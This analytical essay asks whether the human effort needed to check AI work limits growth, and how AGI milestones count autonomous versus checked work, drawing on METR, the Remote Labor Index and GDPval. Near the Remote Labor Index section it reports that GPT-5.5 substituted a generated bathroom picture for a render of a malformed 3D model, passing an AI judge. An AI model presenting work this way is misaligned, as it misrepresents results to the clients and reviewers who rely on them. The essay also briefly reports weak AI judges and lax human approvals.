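Human work other than checking could also hold growth back. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats a task as a series of decisions, some of which are novel, meaning that the AI can't predict what the person wants. Someone has to specify those decisions, check the results, correct mistakes and divide up the work. The human effort needed for each of these grows in proportion to the size of the task, however good the agents are.

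In Liang's simulations, specifying one novel decision takes one unit of effort. When 30% of decisions are novel, a person spends 0.84 units per decision with an ordinary agent and 0.36 with a much better one. Neither figure falls as tasks get longer. Even with perfect automatic checks, people would still have to specify what they want, because a test can show that an answer is wrong without showing which answer the person had in mind.

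Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth is built into the assumptions, and thinks the most likely way to avoid it is an agent that learns during the task. If one decision in ten is novel throughout, a person has to specify 100 decisions in a task of 1,000 decisions and 200 in a task of 2,000. If the chance that a decision is novel is instead inversely proportional to the number already made, the person specifies about seven or eight in the shorter task and less than one more in the longer one. As of March 2026, Liang knew of no system that learned this well.

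Even if Liang is right about single tasks, the economy could still grow quickly. Output per hour grows when each unit of work takes less effort, and better agents reduce that effort. In the simulations, effort per decision falls from 0.84 to 0.36 units, so the same person can direct 2.3 times as much work. Growth from this source ends only when effort per decision stops falling. Liang predicts gains comparable to those from electricity or computing, rather than explosive growth, because AI mainly speeds up the routine part of the work. Liang doesn't claim that the bottleneck is permanent.

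People may also need to step in less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) emphasises that the gains from AI depend on how tasks are arranged, since every handover has a cost. As AI becomes more reliable, it can do more consecutive tasks between handovers.

### Queues at the checking stage

If checking is becoming a bottleneck, unfinished work should pile up waiting to be checked. The clearest signs are in software, where the load per reviewer doubled at the company that doubled its output. Liang cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. The developers wrote more code with AI, but their companies delivered software no faster. Liang also cites a Google survey of about 39,000 professionals. Three quarters felt more productive with AI, but each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2%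 lower delivery stability. These figures reflect tools from 2025 or earlier, and they don't show how much of the delay came from checking.

Science could develop a similar queue. AI can suggest hypotheses in seconds, but as Liang points out, laboratory experiments and clinical trials take time however capable the AI is. A longer list of untested hypotheses isn't necessarily a problem, because a scientist who can test five ideas a year is better off choosing them from fifty than from ten, as long as choosing doesn't take too long.

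In computer security, reports will pile up if AI finds software flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. For each report, a maintainer has to confirm the flaw, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything, so checking is only part of the delay. Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, so most fixes could wait, but maintainers can't be sure in advance which ones.

A queue shows that AI has sped up one stage of the work more than the next. Total output may still be growing, and AI may go on to speed up the later stages too.

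### Ways to need less human checking

The most obvious remedy is to automate the checks. Catalini and colleagues allow for this, but once a machine can do a check, such as running a test, they count it as ordinary execution. They therefore define human verification as whatever machines can't yet do, so automation can't eliminate it. The effect on growth depends on how much checking is left for people. In mathematics a person may have to read only nine lines, whereas judging a business strategy still takes an expert and perhaps years of waiting. AI checkers can further reduce the work left for people, but they make many of the same mistakes as the AI that generated the output.

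Sampling can save even more time. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of outputs contain an error, a firm needs to check about 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors. The sample size is nearly the same for 10,000 outputs as for a million. At 109 minutes per output, reviewing the sample takes 545 hours, while reviewing all million outputs would take 1.8 million hours, so human effort doesn't have to grow in proportion to AI output. But up to 10,000 of the million outputs could still be wrong. That makes sampling a poor safeguard where one failure can bring down a whole system, and Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to a single weak link can be very costly.

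Insurance turns an uncertain loss into a regular payment, so a firm can use work it can't fully check. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to sell guaranteed results and pay for failures. An insurer would have good reason to measure error rates, which many users don't measure. But customers may all use the same model, so one fault could affect them all. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of a claim in a year, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If the claims would all come from one shared fault, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 claims at once. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve. Insurance probably works best for frequent, small errors that are discovered quickly.

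Making firms liable for the harm their AI causes would give them a reason to check more. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm spends more on checking when it pays more of the cost of its errors, and as little as it can when it pays none. Liability should therefore make output more trustworthy, but it doesn't make checking faster. It could even slow recorded growth by stopping firms from using work that looks productive but does more harm than good. Courts would also struggle with harm that appears years later or is spread across many people.

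Earlier technologies needed checking too, and people adapted. Factories hired inspectors when mass production began, and in the 1920s engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed statistical methods so that factories didn't have to inspect every part. Workers whose tasks AI takes over could likewise move into checking, so the supply of checkers isn't fixed. It may grow slowly, though, because a good checker needs years of experience and AI is taking over some of the work that provides it. Inspection didn't stop mass production from spreading, but US incomes still grew at only about 2% a year, so the precedent gives little support for expecting explosive growth.

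## Milestones that require autonomy and milestones that count checked work

Some definitions of advanced AI count only work that AI does without human help, while others count any sufficiently large effect, however much human checking goes into it. Nobody sets a condition much like the first for mass production by dating it from when factories could do without inspectors.

### What the definitions require

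OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify how much human involvement "highly autonomous" allows, so a system that worked alone for a week and then had a manager check its report might or might not qualify. OpenAI's April 2026 principles put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

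Surveys of AI researchers set a stricter condition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) adds "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine counts even if nobody uses it. In the largest of these surveys, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers put the chance of reaching this point at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

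These dates depend heavily on the wording. When the same survey asked about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). That is 69 years later than the date for machines that beat people at every task. The two dates should be close, because such machines could also do every occupation. Neither question counts work done with human help, so checking can't explain the gap. Respondents apparently picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation".

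Leopold Aschenbrenner popularised the term "drop-in remote worker" in 2024 for an AI system that joins a company much as a new employee would and finishes projects by itself. This condition is weaker than "unaided", because managers review new employees' work too.

Forecasters at AI Futures use the term *automated coder* for AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the milestone as the point at which such a company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This choice is hypothetical, so the company can reach the milestone while still employing all its engineers and having them check the AI's code. A broader AI Futures milestone requires AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US.

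The grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI by its effects, which must be at least comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Checked work counts toward both that definition and the growth thresholds of 20% to 30% a year if its effect is large enough. It would also count toward a revenue threshold, although the AI Futures Project points out that it is unclear how much revenue would correspond to AGI.

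The 2018 survey in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) used milestones that fall between these two kinds. It asked when AI systems could do 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks at least as well as a typical person. AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer, who would still be there to check the work.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to rate performance and autonomy on separate scales. Their performance levels compare a system with skilled adults, while their autonomy levels range from a tool that a person controls to an agent that acts by itself. A model could therefore rank as an expert even if people used it only for advice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also separates the two. One measure tracks how much AI research AI systems perform, and another how well people can oversee AI agents and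 intervene.

### An argument against requiring autonomy

If a milestone is supposed to show when AI will have large effects, there is a simple argument against requiring autonomy:

1. Large effects require only a large supply of acceptable work at a low total cost, including the cost of checking, redoing failures and missing errors.
2. AI systems whose work people or machines check can provide that supply.
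3. A milestone that requires autonomy doesn't count such work.
4. An autonomy milestone can therefore arrive after the effects that it was meant to mark.

Whether premise 1 holds depends on how large the effects have to be. Growth of nearly 7% a year seems compatible with a person reviewing every output, but growth of 20% to 30% would be hard to sustain that way.

The evidence for premise 2 varies by type of work. Machine-checked proofs support it best, because no one has to read the thousands of failed attempts. The GDPval calculations support it for well-specified office tasks. Legal memos and literature reviews weaken it, because checking them takes much of the time AI was supposed to save. The Claude Code approval experiment also weakens it, because most testers approved a dangerous command, so their checking prevented little harm.

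The company that doubled its code output is ambiguous evidence, because some of the gain may reflect what AI can do with light checking rather than with careful checking.

Premise 3 is true of the surveys' "unaided machines", less clearly true of OpenAI's charter, and false of a drop-in worker whose manager reads the results.

### Faster research before full automation

The closest thing to a test of the conclusion comes from AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating that research, not from more computing power or other inputs. The threshold doesn't require the AI to work unsupervised.

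Anthropic has said it may meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks Anthropic already has. In that investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive forecast from August gave less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

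Anthropic still employs engineers and researchers who direct and check the AI's work. In August, the three forecasters' median dates for the automated coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. A large effect on research therefore seems to have come before the autonomy milestone, which is consistent with the argument that this can happen.

The gap may turn out to be short. After METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning in full.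 Faster research at one company also does not yet amount to an effect on the wider economy.

### What changes when people stop checking

The best defence of autonomy conditions comes from the economics of growth. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments that AI could cause explosive growth. Doubling both workers and machines roughly doubles output, and having more people work on new ideas raises it further. Firms can reinvest profits in machines but can't manufacture people. If AI could do people's work, firms could increase labour the way they increase capital, by buying computers to run more AI workers and using the extra output to buy still more computers.

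If a person has to check all the work, the reviewers' capacity limits how much gets accepted. If ten reviewers can each accept 3.7 hours' worth of work in an hour, together they can accept 37 hours' worth, and doubling the number of AI agents doesn't raise that total. If nobody has to review the work, doubling the agents can double the output, at least until chips, electricity or customers run short.

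Anthropic's staff are already running into this limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half their working week, or the whole week if the output doubled again. Employees have responded by building tools that show what agents are doing and by monitoring groups of agents.

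Estimates for the automated coder also suggest that autonomy matters. Lifland and colleagues give Kokotajlo's median estimates that AI made coding about twice as fast in August and that the milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. That would leave a person three minutes for each hour the work used to take. Reviewing an hour's work at GDPval's rate takes 16 minutes, so a company couldn't reach the milestone while people still read everything that slowly.

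Lifland and colleagues assume that the gain from AI, meaning the speedup minus one, doubles every five months. Growing from a gain of 1 to 19, or from a speedup of 2 to 20, takes about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Estimates of the current speedup range from at most 1.2 in METR's second trial to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Starting from a speedup of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027. Better measurements of how much AI helps people who check its work would therefore make this autonomy forecast more precise.

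Autonomy milestones also have the practical advantage that researchers can test what an agent does without help before companies use it widely, whereas growth figures appear only after the economy has changed.

### Between full checking and none

People can also check a sample of the work, or only the final results. The table assumes that a reviewer works 2,000 hours a year and that the AI's work is always acceptable. It measures the AI's work by how long a professional would need to do it.

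| What the reviewer checks | Review time per 1,000 hours of work | Most work one reviewer can cover in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every output, at GDPval's rate | 270 hours | 7,400 hours |
| One output in ten | 27 hours | 74,000 hours |
| The result of each 40-hour project, for half an hour | 12.5 hours | 160,000 hours |
| A fixed sample of 300 outputs | 545 hours in total, however much work there is | No limit from review time |

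Checking one output in ten lets each reviewer cover ten times as much work, but doubling the amount of work still requires twice as many reviewers. If reviewers check a sample of fixed size instead, their number doesn't have to grow with the amount of work, so AI labour can multiply in the way Erdil and Besiroglu describe even though people still do some checking. But each new model or kind of task needs a new sample.

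Less checking also lets more errors through. If 5% of outputs contain a serious error and reviewers catch every error in what they read, checking one output in ten leaves serious errors in 4.5% of the finished work. A company might tolerate that rate in internal summaries but not in prescriptions, where errors can do more harm.

The defence therefore supports a more specific condition for growth than autonomy, namely that output can increase without a proportional increase in human effort. A firm can meet that condition without removing people entirely.

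### What the tests count

In the Remote Labor Index, an AI agent attempts each freelance project without help, and human evaluators then judge the result. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the 240 projects, which come from 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than \$140,000, or about 25 hours and \$580 per project.

The best score so far is Claude Fable 5's 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, up from six when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the test. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, so a time horizon would describe these results poorly.

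A success rate of 15.8% may still be too low to save a client money. If the client hires a professional whenever the agent fails, each attempt saves an average of about \$92 in professional fees (15.8% of \$580). If attempts cost more than that on average, the client loses money even if review is free. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to \$150 per project, though many attempts will have cost less. A rejected draft earns no credit in the index, even if a professional could finish it quickly.

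Even this test of autonomy depends on people to check the results. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its evaluators with an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. People would therefore have rejected at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture should have shown the project's 3D model, which was malformed, but a checker would have had to open the 3D file to notice.

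The index thus measures how often agents succeed without help, but not whether a client could use their work without reading it first. A high score wouldn't mean full automation of these professions either. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the index and in GDPval are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike a whole job.

OpenAI's October success rates for its own research, 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% for four-to-eight-hour ones, also count only unaided work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents with some help completed over 70% of these tasks. The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports,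 and an intervention could be anything from a one-line answer to an hour of debugging.

OpenAI also asked researchers how much they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer, according to EconoTimes, was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. This resembles the test for an automated coder, which is whether a company would give up all its software engineers to keep it. But the question was hypothetical, and the researchers valued the agents as they use them now, with human help.

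Productivity trials are designed to count work that AI does with human help, because people may use AI however they like and the researchers time the whole job. The same model could cut a developer's time on a job by 18%, the estimate for returning developers in METR's second trial, and complete 46% of its tasks when working unaided as an agent.

### One forecast question, written two ways

A forecaster could ask about freelance projects like those in the Remote Labor Index in either of these ways:

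| | Work without help | Checked work |
|---|---|---|
| Question | By the end of 2028, will an AI agent complete at least half of the projects acceptably, with no human input after the brief? | By the end of 2028, will professionals who may use AI finish the projects in half the time, with no more serious errors than professionals without AI? |
| Evidence that would settle it | The agent's score on the index, with human evaluators and the current standard | A randomised trial that times prompting, waiting, review and repairs, and audits the finished work of both groups |
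| Latest evidence | 15.8% | No comparable trial of freelance projects |

The checked version needn't come true first. Take the GDPval formula for one try, leave out the model's running time, and let a rejected draft save a share *d* of the work. With acceptance rate *w* and review share *r*, the job takes

*r* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*)

of the time it would take by hand. For the professional to finish in half the time, this has to be at most 0.5.

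| Review share | Work saved by a rejected draft | Acceptance rate needed to halve the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Half | 20% |
| 27% | Half | 54% |
| 27% | None | 77% |

The checked version needs an acceptance rate of 20% if reviews are quick and rejected drafts are useful, which is not far above Fable 5's 15.8%. If reviews are slow and rejected drafts are useless, it needs 77%, and the version without help would come true first. Predicting which will happen sooner therefore requires measuring review time and how much of a rejected draft people can reuse.

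Neither question covers when clients can stop checking. One that did would have to require a much higher success rate, or limit serious errors in work that nobody has read.

### What a good definition should specify

A milestone's definition should specify who checks the work, because the Center for AI Safety's evaluators and its AI judge gave very different verdicts on the same work.

A milestone that counts checked work should also limit the human time per unit of accepted work, including instructions, review and repairs. Counting interventions is less informative, since one long intervention can use up all the time the AI saved.

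Finally, a milestone that counts checked work should state how many errors checkers can miss and how to measure them. Requiring zero is too strict, because people also make mistakes. A fairer standard is that serious errors are no more common than in professionals' work, with independent experts auditing samples of both.

Milestones based on effects also need a baseline. Anthropic's policy compares its pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compares it with the pace a year earlier. AI may already have been speeding up the research a year earlier, so twice that pace could be more than twice the baseline in Anthropic's policy.

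One definition that meets these requirements is AI that does most remote office work at a lower total cost than people and makes serious errors no more often than professionals do. Clients' staff could spend at most three minutes on each hour of work it replaces, which corresponds to the 20-fold speedup that Kokotajlo expects from an automated coder. A 20-minute limit would allow a full review at GDPval's rate and a few minutes of instructions, and AI would probably reach the milestone sooner.
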